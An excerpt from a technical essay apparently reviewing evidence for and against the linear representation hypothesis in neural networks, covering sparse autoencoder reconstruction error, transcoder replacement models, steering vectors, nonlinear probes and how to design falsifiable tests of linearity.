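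Any system has to apply some rules tacitly, without looking them up, because otherwise looking up each rule would require looking up another. If a player chooses a move by consulting a mental chessboard, we still have to explain how the player chooses a move on the mental board. Similarly, finding a direction that is active on Arabic text doesn't explain how the network recognizes Arabic. The network might check only for letters of the alphabet, or it might use grammar as well.

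This doesn't contradict the strong version, which concerns the features in a network's activations and not rules that exist only in its weights. But it does undermine using the catalog to infer that a model is safe. Many animals behave as if they were trying to maximize their number of descendants, but they have no representation of that goal. A model could likewise mislead people through a collection of separate habits, and a researcher looking for a deception feature wouldn't find one.

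The argument shows only that this is possible. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. But a safety check that relies on a complete catalog of features has to rule out the possibility, which no such catalog can do.

### Linear features in nonlinear mechanisms

In the discussion of the essay, one reader doubted that existing techniques could distinguish a network that violates the strong version from one whose directions mean nothing to people. Smith replied that a structure that has a clear function in an algorithm but doesn't fit the description in terms of directions would be strong evidence against the strong version. He cited the circle of weekdays, but granted that someone could rescue the hypothesis by making "feature" vaguer.

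Another question was whether every transformer already contains such structures. Much of a transformer consists of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), layers of neurons that apply a nonlinear function. Smith answered that "Toy Models of Superposition" treats MLPs as operating approximately on linear features, with the rest behaving like noise. The discussion also clarified that a hypothesis about linear features doesn't require the mechanisms acting on them to be linear.

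The Linear Representation Hypothesis should not require all computation to be linear, because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, which can't compute XOR. Even if the mechanisms are substantially nonlinear, the hypothesis restricts the format in which one step passes its results to the next. Some recurrent networks violate that restriction because they store a symbol's position by magnitude. Allowing nonlinear computation does make a catalog of features less informative, because the catalog no longer determines how the features interact.

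In a later comment, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He now thinks it was always likely to fail because it leads to a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, he asks, how does the feature understand the concept? This argument seems too quick, because nothing has to understand the feature as long as later layers respond to it appropriately.

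Smith noted in passing that stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict a true set of features, on which any sufficiently wide and well-tuned sparse autoencoder should converge. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

### Training the dictionary twice

One way to look for a true set of features is to train the same kind of dictionary twice from different random starting weights and see which features recur. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did this with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the second run. In a dictionary of a million, about thirty times as large, only about 22,000 did.

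Many of the recurring features were copies of single neurons. The other features varied more between runs, stayed closer to their random starting values, and poorly matched how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. These results are not what we would expect if the runs were converging on the same features, but they don't prove that the other features are artifacts, since two runs might each find a different part of a huge set of rare features.

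A newer approach with more encouraging results splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Each weight matrix is divided into components that read one direction and write another, and the aim is to use only a few of them on any given input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that one such method used roughly 6,500 to 7,000 components of a small language model, whether researchers made half or four times the usual number available. In the same comparison, transcoders used more features when more were available.

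This result fits Smith's suggestion that circuits may be the primary objects and features a byproduct. However, the components are not yet a complete description. The survey notes that an adversarial search could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the model's output.

### The error that sparse autoencoders leave

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation *h* into an approximation $\hat h$, leaving an error $e = h - \hat h$. If the autoencoder's dictionary is merely incomplete, the error should consist of features still missing from the dictionary. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark, 2024) investigates what the error contains, using published sparse autoencoders for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

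They fitted a matrix *B* to predict the error from the activation, $e \approx Bh$, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on 97,000 others. If a dictionary lacks some direction, the error will contain that direction whenever the feature is active, so a linear function of the activation has a good chance of predicting it. The matrix explained about half of the error overall, with values from 15% to 72% for different autoencoders. They call the rest nonlinear error and measure it as the share of the activation's variance that neither the autoencoder nor the matrix explains:

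$$1 - R^2(h,\ \hat h + Bh).$$

In the middle layers, this share stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, provided that the number of active entries stayed the same. Larger dictionaries reduced only the linearly predictable part. (In some other layers, the nonlinear share did fall a little.)

Three further tests suggest that the two parts of the error are different in kind:

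- A new sparse autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability.
- A slower and more careful way of choosing dictionary entries reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear share almost unchanged.
- When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

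The last result matters most, because it means that the nonlinear error isn't just noise that the model ignores.

### Why nonlinear error needn't mean nonlinear features

A sparse autoencoder can leave nonlinear error even when the features are linear, because "nonlinear" describes how the error depends on the activation. Suppose an entry for French contributes only when a text's French value is above 0.5. A text with a value of 0.4 then leaves an error of 0.4, while a text with a value of 0.6 leaves none. No linear function can match an error that rises to 0.5 and then drops to zero. The more careful choice of entries should have corrected many of these mistakes, so they probably aren't the main explanation.

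Missing features can also look nonlinear. Suppose they account for 10% of the activations' variance and are independent of the features in the dictionary, and that each group's variance is spread evenly across all dimensions. The best linear prediction of the error is then one tenth of the activation, which explains only 10% of the error's variance. The other 90% counts as nonlinear, even though every missing feature is a direction. But if larger dictionaries were gradually learning these features, the nonlinear share should have shrunk, so this explanation works only if none of the tested dictionaries could learn them.

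*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) offers a third possibility, that features are encoded additively but are not linearly accessible. It introduces a sparse autoencoder that finds one feature, subtracts it, and looks for the next in what remains, much like the probe that worked on the small recurrent networks. Each step is linear, but the feature it finds may depend on the earlier subtractions.

Sparse autoencoders can also fail for reasons unrelated to the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on artificial data consisting of sums of 3,200 known directions. One common type explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions, while another type recovered 99.9% of them. The first type left a third of the variance unexplained even though the data were linear by construction. Evidently, a dictionary can also explain most of the variance without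 finding the right features.

A similar caution applies to trained networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes sparse autoencoders trained on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves. Researchers could reconstruct the board using the best autoencoder with a score of 0.85, while linear probes scored 0.98. Some of the information the autoencoders missed was therefore available as a direction in the model's activations.

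Curved features could also slow a dictionary's progress. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers what happens if a common feature is a curve or surface instead of a single direction. An autoencoder might reduce its error more by covering that curve or surface with thousands of entries than by learning rare features. The paper doesn't determine whether this happens in practice, and its toy experiments give some reason to doubt it.

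### Coffee shops in San Francisco

A few months earlier, in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah had used the phrase "dark matter" to refer specifically to rare features. He discussed a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features, including features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods. But Claude can also provide information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, so there should be at least a hundred times as many features, each much rarer. He thought these rare features might be the vast majority, and that researchers might never be able to find the rarest ones.

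Smith objects that this kind of inference assumes a model can't know something without having a feature for it, an assumption Dennett attacked. Claude might answer questions about a coffee shop without having a feature for the shop, by working out the answers from features for the street, the type of business and the words of the question.

Olah's reading can be tested, because features that are rare in general text are common in some specialized text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. These autoencoders left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and a linear map could predict less of that error. We should expect this if the general-purpose autoencoders had missed many medical features. But the remaining error was more purely nonlinear, so the result supports Olah's reading for part of the dark matter and leaves the rest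 unexplained.

It is arithmetically possible that rare features explain the rest of the error. A billion features, each active on one word in 100 million, would average ten active features per word. But each would appear only about once in the training data of a dictionary trained on 100 million words, so the dictionary would have little chance of learning it. A defender who always attributes the error to features too rare to find has made the claim untestable. They could instead test for a specific rare feature, for example by collecting thousands of sentences about one coffee shop and checking whether the model has a direction that distinguishes it from the other shops on its street.

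### Rebuilding the network from its features

If features capture everything that matters, a network rebuilt from them should behave like the original. Ameisen and colleagues rebuilt an 18-layer language model by replacing all of its MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and every later one. The transcoder had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per word, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The rebuilt model's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

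The test was fairly demanding because it used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors in early layers also affect the inputs to later ones, so small errors can accumulate. Still, half of the answers changed, even though the replacement did not alter attention.

The most interesting part of a computation can happen in attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They attributed the answer "B" to a feature active on the text following "(B)", but could not explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The model picked out the correct option through attention, which their method takes as given.

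When Ameisen and colleagues study a single prompt, they add the error back at every layer, so the rebuilt model's output matches the original's exactly. This match is not evidence for linear features, because the correction is whatever makes the outputs agree. The correction is like the invented feature that absorbs all of a probe's mistakes, except that they label it as error and show where it matters. On one prompt, a disguised request for a program to search for passwords, nearly everything they found on the disguised words was error. A safety check would need the catalog of features to work on prompts like this.

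They also changed features and compared the effects in the rebuilt and original models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over later layers. Rebuilt models with larger dictionaries matched the original's answers more often but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects. If larger dictionaries described the computation more completely, they should have improved on both.

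Results from three 2026 papers vary with the task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports that the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the same most likely next word as the original 98.7% of the time, but only on a small set of prompts from one kind of task. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator. The pictures kept their composition and style but lost accuracy in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* found that an image classifier worked well with replacements in its late layers, but did worse when the replacements covered every layer and every part of the image.

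A larger reconstruction error can also do less to change the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear map to correct the output. This version reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's. So some of what transcoders reconstruct makes little difference to behavior. The remaining neurons were still no substitute for a full catalog of features. For pairs of words that often occur together, the best transcoder feature responded to the right pair 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

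Neurons also read and write along directions, so their success is consistent with linear features. But a list of neurons and a list of transcoder features can both represent much of the same computation, which is evidence against there being one correct list of units.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a stricter check that compares three tests. Researchers can replace one layer at a time, replace all layers at once and give each replacement the original model's activations, or replace all layers at once and give each replacement the activations that earlier replacements produced. If every replacement exactly reproduced its layer's computation, all three tests would give similar results. A replacement that does well only on the original activations has not captured the whole computation.

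### Telling rare features from something else

Researchers would need to find three things to show that the remaining error isn't made of features. The error would have to stop shrinking as dictionaries grow, affect the model's behavior, and be better explained by a nonlinear account. The first two conditions have some support. In Gemma 2's middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size over the range that Engels and colleagues tested, and restoring it improved the model's predictions. But neither result rules out the possibility that the error consists of features too rare to learn, or that training settled on a suboptimal dictionary.

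The third condition is the hardest to meet. A flexible enough nonlinear model could fit any error, just as a large enough dictionary could memorize every activation. A nonlinear account would therefore have to be about as simple as the dictionary it replaces, predict the error on new text, and let researchers work out how to change an activation to get a particular output. Csordás and colleagues had such an account for their small recurrent networks. Their formula for the scales let them replace one symbol with another where swapping subspaces had failed. For Gemma 2, Engels and colleagues could predict only 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error from the dictionary features of earlier parts of the model.

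## Designing a test that linearity can fail

Researchers could decide whether the error that sparse autoencoders leave in Gemma 2 consists of features only if they had an account of everything the model represents. A claim about a single feature is much easier to test. Lee and colleagues want each claim of linearity tied to a specific feature, model, layer and dataset, and they give a formula for what such a claim means.

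### The formula and its loose ends

Fix a model *M*, a location *l* inside it (a layer and a position in the text) and a distribution *D* from which the inputs come. Write *h(x)* for the activation at that location when the input is *x*. The feature *f* needs a rule $y_f$ that gives its correct value for every input, a loss $\ell_f$ that scores how wrong a reading is, and a tolerance ε. It is linearly decodable if there are a matrix *W* and a vector *b* such that

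$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\ell_f\big(W h(x)+b,\ y_f(x)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Here *Wh(x)* + *b* is the output of a linear probe, and $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}$ is the average over inputs from *D*. If the feature is "French" and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the left-hand side is the probe's error rate. An ε of 0.05 then allows one mistake in twenty texts.

To test the separate claim that the model uses the feature, the researcher specifies an intervention $I_f$ that should change the feature, replaces *h(x)* with $I_f(h(x))$, and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

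Both claims can now fail a test, which is a clear improvement on "some features are directions". But whoever runs the test still has to choose what the symbols stand for, and some choices make it impossible for the claims to fail.

The tolerance is the most obvious problem. If only 3% of the texts are French, a probe that always outputs "not French" has an error of 3% and passes at ε = 0.05. Balanced data fix this case, but the formula doesn't require them. The formula also has no tolerance for use, so it doesn't specify how many interventions have to work.

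Nothing restricts the loss either. Take the two circles, with French texts at radius 2 and the others at radius 1. Let *W* leave the activation unchanged, and let the loss be 0 whenever the rule "French if the output is longer than 1.5" gives the right answer. The average loss is zero, so this textbook example of a nonlinear representation counts as linearly decodable, even though the nonlinear step now happens in the loss. To prevent this, the loss should do no more than compare a reading with a threshold, pick the largest of several readings, or measure the distance between a reading and the correct number.

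A lot also depends on who chooses $y_f$ and when, as the Othello network showed. Lee and colleagues have the researcher choose in advance how many dimensions an interchange intervention swaps, but they set no upper limit. Swapping every dimension replaces the whole activation, so getting the predicted output would then be no evidence that the feature occupies a direction or a small subspace.

The choice of data can change the result of a linearity test. *Causality ≠ Invariance* examines vectors that make a language model perform a task it has seen only in examples. Vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A direction that passes the test on one question format may therefore be useless on the other, so a claim about "the" direction for a concept has to specify the format.

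It would be natural to ask for more data or a stricter tolerance, but neither would help much with these problems.

Three additions would help make linearity falsifiable: a cap on the number of dimensions, a control that should fail, and a specific nonlinear alternative. The control applies the same procedure where success would be meaningless, such as to a network with random weights. Researchers fit the nonlinear alternative to the same data, so that if the linear account does poorly, they can check whether the alternative does better.

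### Beating chance is too easy

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested linearity statistically in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They labeled 2,458 sentences, such as a request for an adventure movie at a certain theater, with three or four of 47 concepts each, such as "location" and "genre". For each combination of concepts, they averaged each model's vectors for the sentences with that combination. Then they left out one combination at a time and predicted its average vector by adding up concept vectors learned from the other combinations.

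For SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine of 0.78, compared with 0.49 when Guo and colleagues shuffled the labels. The correct combination was among the five nearest 59% of the time, compared with 4% with shuffled labels. Results for vectors from OpenAI and LLaMA-2 were also better than with shuffled labels, with *p* below 0.01.

This is a sensible test of additive encoding, because it predicts combinations that played no part in the fit. But its null hypothesis is that the concepts and the vectors are unrelated, and a largely nonlinear representation would also lead researchers to reject that. Suppose that two features *s* and *p*, each +1 or −1 and independent, produce the activation

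$$h = s\,u + p\,v + 2sp\,t,$$

where *u*, *v* and *t* are perpendicular directions of length 1. The additive part accounts for 2/6 of the variation and the interaction for 4/6. A sum of feature vectors still does far better than shuffled labels, which explain almost nothing in a large sample, so the null hypothesis falls even though two thirds of the variation isn't additive. Guo and colleagues do report what their sums fail to explain, and they acknowledge that it could come from nonlinearity, missing concepts or poor labels.

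Their results for BERT, an early language model from Google, also show why shuffled labels aren't enough of a control. Before any training, the cosine was nearly the same with the real labels (0.9884) as with shuffled ones (0.9882), and they conclude that additive structure emerges from training. But the right combination was among the five nearest to the untrained model's predicted vector 44% of the time, the same as after a million training steps. (Other checkpoints scored 48% to 55%.) An untrained network probably just blends the vectors of the words in a sentence, and sentences about the same concepts share words.

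Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, did include untrained networks. They trained linear probes on the second-to-last layer of two image classifiers to detect properties that people had annotated in photographs, and tested whether accuracy exceeded 50%, which it did for most properties. But probes could also detect some of these properties, such as whether an image was unusually dark or bright, from an untrained network or the raw pixels.

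In the same paper's experiments with artificial images of simple shapes, a linear function of the pixels already predicted a shape's horizontal position with a correlation of 0.92, and a trained network raised this only to 0.99. For shape type, the correlation rose from 0.26 to 1.00, so the network had clearly made that variable linearly predictable. These experiments left out periodic variables such as orientation because networks may map them to curved surfaces. That was reasonable for testing a theory about other variables, but it removed the cases in which linearity was most likely to fail.

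Beating 50% is a weak test of linearity. On 10,000 balanced images, a probe with 52% accuracy is four standard errors above chance, but nobody would call a property linearly represented if the best linear probe got it wrong almost half the time.

Researchers can design a test that linearity could fail by making it the null hypothesis. They assume that the best linear probe's error is at most ε and reject this if the measured error is too high to be explained by chance. With ε = 5% and 8,000 independent test texts, the standard error is about 0.24 percentage points, so a measured error of 6% would be enough to reject the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues point out that the usual tests instead use one particular model of a network without linear structure as the null hypothesis, so they can only rule out that model.

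### What random networks can do

A random network is a useful control only if randomizing the weights should destroy the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A second language model described each entry in an autoencoder's dictionary from example texts, and was then scored on how well it could use the description to pick out the words that activated the entry. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random networks, particularly the larger ones. They fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

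This isn't evidence against linearity, because a random network still responds similarly to "cat" wherever the word occurs. It may well have a direction for "cat", which an autoencoder would be right to find. But in trained networks, the entries responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, while in random networks they mostly stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth. Random weights are therefore a poor control when testing for the identity of a word, but a much better one when testing for something the network has to compute.

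*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomizes the dictionary instead of the network. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries with partly random components scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 for partly random, 0.90 for fully trained), on detecting concepts from single entries (0.69 and 0.72) and on targeted edits (0.73 and 0.72). But at least one of these controls let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine of 0.8). A direction that starts out perpendicular to a feature can then reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, which may be enough to score well, so a control that is supposed to fail has to be unable to learn what is being tested.

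### A nonlinear rival that won

Lee and colleagues cite White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, as evidence that linear probes can miss structure. The experiment concerned dependency trees, which link each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. An earlier probe by Hewitt and Manning learns a matrix *B* so that the distance between two transformed activations, $\|Bh_i - Bh_j\|$, matches the number of links between the two words. White and colleagues replaced this distance with

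$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|Bh_i - Bh_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)}.$$

This is a distance based on a radial basis function (RBF), and it adds no parameters to the matrix, so the comparison looks unusually fair. They tested both probes on a multilingual version of BERT. The table gives the percentage of links that each probe recovered and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances:

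| Language | Links, linear | Links, RBF | Correlation, linear | Correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF probe recovered significantly more links than the linear probe in every language, while two other nonlinear probes did not consistently outperform it. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least some syntactic information nonlinearly.

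The formula doesn't support that conclusion. $d_{ij}$ always increases with $\|Bh_i - Bh_j\|$, so for any matrix *B* the two probes rank the pairs of words in the same order. The method that builds a tree from the distances uses only their order, and so does a rank correlation. The linear probe would therefore recover the same 62.8% of links if it used the matrix from the English RBF probe. This means a linear map with that score exists, although the original training procedure didn't produce it.

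The RBF distance probably helped by changing what the probe learned. It has a maximum, so training mostly rewards telling close words from the rest and depends little on how far apart distant words are. White and colleagues give much the same explanation for why the probe did better on links than on correlation. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, used a simpler design and also found an RBF probe more effective on BERT, but a higher score alone can't rule out that the gain came from this change in training.

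A rival must be able to give answers that no permitted linear probe can give. A probe that measures distance from the origin meets this condition for the two circles, because no line separates them. For testing how a model uses a representation, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues provide one candidate in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, where they intervene along paths that follow the curved shape of the activations. On a circle of weekdays, a straight path from Monday to Thursday cuts through the middle, where no day lies, while a curved path passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, so the two paths should produce different outputs along the way.

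### When steering fails

Steering often works badly, which might seem to refute linear use directly. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviors and personality traits, using LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each behavior, they made a vector by subtracting the average activation for answers that didn't show the behavior from the average for answers that did. They added between −1.5 and 1.5 times this vector to the model's activations and measured how fast its preference for the answer showing the behavior rose as the multiplier increased. On several datasets, the preference fell for almost half the questions.

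The answer format could produce this even if the behavior has a perfect direction. If each unit of the vector raises the preference for the behavior by 1 and the preference for the letter A over B by 2, the preference for the intended answer rises by 3 when that answer is A and falls by 1 when it is B. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters to prevent such a bias, but still found that models were easier to steer towards one letter, or towards "Yes" or "No", depending on the dataset. This bias explained much of the variation on some datasets and very little on others. They leave open whether the unsteerable behaviors lack a linear representation, combine several behaviors, or just had poor data.

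*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks for the cause in the activations of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on 36 such datasets. Each pair of opposite answers gives one difference vector. Steering was more reliable when these vectors pointed in similar directions and when the steering direction separated the two kinds of answer well. The study attributes unreliable steering to behaviors that a straight direction approximates poorly.

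Unreliable steering may mean that the model doesn't use the concept linearly, but it could also mean that one name covers several linear features. Suppose half the questions about "ambition" depend on a direction for wealth and the other half on a perpendicular direction for fame. Difference vectors from the two halves then have a cosine of zero, and their average points halfway between the two directions and fits neither well. A researcher could separate the questions by topic beforehand and build a vector for each group. If steering becomes reliable within the groups, the problem was that the label combined separate features. If it doesn't, and a curved intervention works on the same questions, the case against linear use becomes much stronger.

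*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) likewise attributes unpredictable steering to overlapping concepts that still combine linearly. Steering can also fail because of the method used. According to *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), hundreds of concepts that had seemed unsteerable could be steered after slight changes to the words and layers used to extract their vectors. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the training objective improved steering of Gemma 2 models. Linear use requires only that some direction works, so one failed vector is weak evidence against it, and a failed search over all directions would be much stronger evidence.

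### 950 concepts and almost no matches

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tests the linear representation hypothesis itself. Shukla reasons that if steering vectors encode concepts, breaking them down into sparse-autoencoder features should reveal the features for those concepts. The test covered 950 concepts in the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-2B-IT, with four steering methods at five layers. The right feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, which was not significantly better than chance for any method at any layer.

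The test had enough data to detect even a small success. If the dictionary had 16,384 entries, a random choice of 20 would include the right one for about 1.2 of the 950 concepts. Six matches would then have been significant, even after correcting for the 20 combinations of method and layer. Shukla's best result corresponds to about four matches, so his prediction clearly failed.

But the prediction follows from linearity only if several auxiliary hypotheses also hold. The steering method must find the concept's direction, the dictionary must contain that direction, and someone must have matched the concept to the right dictionary entry. The measured angles must also be meaningful, which depends on the choice of inner product.

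Features missing from the dictionary are an obvious possible explanation. When *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* made some of its artificial features much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. But even an 8% recovery rate would yield 76 of 950 concepts, far more than four. The rate may differ in Gemma, but missing features would have to be much more common there to explain the result on their own.

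The steering vectors are more likely to be at fault. Shukla found that vectors calculated directly from activations mostly matched features for formatting and syntax. If twenty such features have slightly larger weights than the concept's feature, the concept falls out of the top 20, even if the vector contains its exact direction. The vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behavior most and were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* explains why this can happen. Many different vectors have the same effect on a model's output, and perpendicular changes to a steering vector preserved 95–100% of its effect. A vector that works therefore needn't resemble the direction the network ordinarily uses.

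Shukla's result is evidence against using steering vectors to infer what a model represents. It is almost no evidence against linearity, because the experiment would have given the same result if the concepts had directions that the steering methods didn't find. Researchers could add a positive control by choosing a dictionary entry, steering the model with it to produce training texts, and checking whether each steering method recovers the entry from those texts. If a method can't recover the direction used to produce the texts, its failure on other concepts is only weak evidence that they lack directions.

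### A worked specification: is the subject plural?

After "The key to the cabinets", a language model should prefer "is" to "are", because "key" is singular. The claim to test is that Gemma-2-2B represents whether the subject is singular or plural with one direction, and uses that direction to choose the verb. All the numbers below are illustrative, and researchers would set their own before looking at any activations.

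The probe reads the output of layer 12 at the last word before the verb, an activation with 2,304 components. The dataset has 20,000 sentences of this form. Half have a plural subject, and whether the nearer noun is plural is independent of whether the subject is. The rule $y_f$ comes from the template that generated the sentence. Training uses 12,000 sentences with 600 subject nouns, and testing uses the other 8,000, with 400 different subject nouns. The nouns have to differ because a linear probe on 2,304 components could memorize an arbitrary label for each of 600 nouns.

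The feature gets one dimension, so the probe produces a single reading and compares it with a threshold. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose the model itself produces the wrong verb in 3% of the sentences. A direction it relies on shouldn't be much less accurate than its answers, so 5% is a reasonable tolerance. The nonlinear rival is a probe with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU neurons. As a control, both probes run on a copy of the model with random weights, where they should be wrong on at least 40% of the test sentences.

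If the linear probe passes, the test of use can begin. It takes pairs of test sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. With *w* for the probe's weights, and *a* for the difference between the average plural and singular activations, scaled so that *w* · *a* = 1, the intervention is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big[w\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big]\,a.$$

The linear intervention moves the base sentence's activation along one direction to give it the source's reading. The test compares this with replacing the whole activation, which should flip the verb in at least 80% of pairs. The rival's intervention changes the activation by gradient descent until the hidden-layer probe's output flips, but it cannot move the activation farther than full replacement does. Moving the activation the same distance along a random direction should flip at most 5% of verbs, and so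 should the rival's intervention when its probe is trained on shuffled labels.

| | Linear decoding | Linear use |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The linear probe is wrong on at most 5% of test sentences | The one-direction intervention flips at least 80% as many verbs as replacing the whole activation |
| Refuted if | The linear probe is wrong on more than 10%, and the hidden-layer probe on at most 5% | No single direction flips even 20% as many, and the rival's intervention flips at least 80% as many |
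| Undecided if | Any other result, or a control succeeds | Any other result, or a control succeeds |

The researchers should reject linear decoding only if doubling the training data from 6,000 to 12,000 sentences lowers the linear probe's error by less than one percentage point. Before rejecting linear use, they should run distributed alignment search on the training sentences to look for the best single direction, in case *a* was a poor choice. If linear use fails but linear decoding holds, that would mean the subject's grammatical number is readable along a direction, but the network relies on it in some other form.

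Some undecided results would still be informative. If both probes fail, the subject's number probably isn't available at this location. If replacing the whole activation rarely flips the verb, later layers may be getting the number from the subject itself, through attention, and the researchers should repeat the test at another location. If the linear probe is wrong on 7% of sentences and the hidden-layer probe on 4%, they can rerun the test on new sentences, but they can't raise the tolerance to 7%.

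## Linearity as a working assumption

Researchers who want to detect harmful requests may see no need for the elaborate test used for plural subjects. They can train a linear probe without believing that the model represents harm as a direction, just as a surveyor can plan a street with plane geometry without believing that the Earth is flat. The ground curves away from a flat plane by about 8 centimeters over one kilometer, which doesn't matter for a street, but by nearly 800 meters over 100 kilometers, which is too much to ignore. On this view, linearity is a choice of method rather than a claim about networks, so researchers should judge it by whether its results are good enough. A counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis would not be a reason to stop using probes that work.

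### What researchers use the hypothesis for

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" goes back to a 1976 paper in cognitive science, which used it for the idea that people mentally place numbers along a line. It became common only recently. Lee and colleagues found two new papers that used it in 2022, then 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They sorted part of this literature by what each paper does with the hypothesis (a paper can appear in more than one row):

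| Use of the hypothesis | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| Theoretical analysis that supports it | 4 |
| Supporting examples | 11 |
| Counterexamples | 6 |
| Analysis of when it holds | 1 |
| Statistical tests | 2 |
| Critical discussion | 7 |
| Premise of a theoretical result | 5 |
| Justification for linear tools | 38 |

Just over half of the entries are in the last row. These papers cite the hypothesis as a reason to use linear probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. If the hypothesis were false for some model, layer and feature, a theorem in the row above that takes linearity as a premise would no longer apply there. Measurements made with a linear probe would still be correct, but the researchers would have lost their reason for choosing that probe.

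Lee and colleagues object that this reason often relies on evidence about other features and layers. Suppose researchers want to detect sarcasm at the 15th layer of a model, and justify a linear probe by citing evidence that "king" and "queen" differ by a fixed direction at the last layer. That evidence doesn't predict whether the probe will work, and the probe's failure wouldn't count against it. Lee and colleagues call a hypothesis used as a slogan in this way "not even wrong", the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for ideas too vague to test.

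The charge seems right about the justification but matters less for the method. If the sarcasm probe works on new texts, that result supports using it without the citation. The practical harm is that a borrowed justification makes trying other methods seem unnecessary. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers who never try nonlinear methods can't rule out that those methods would have worked better.

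### The case for assuming linearity

Linear probes are useful partly because they can't do much computation of their own. If a powerful probe recovers the grammatical structure of a sentence, it may have learned to parse sentences by itself. Lee and colleagues note that Hewitt and Manning made their 2019 probe for sentence structure linear to prevent this, not to support any hypothesis about representation. The choice would have made sense even if Hewitt and Manning had thought networks represent many things nonlinearly.

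Linear tools also take little compute and are easy to understand. For an activation with 4,096 components, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while a probe with a hidden layer of 64 neurons has about 262,000. Barez and colleagues explain that linearity makes analysis tractable because simple methods can then find, measure and change a feature. A researcher who has found a direction can immediately try adding it to activations, whereas changing a feature with a nonlinear probe usually requires a separate search for each activation.

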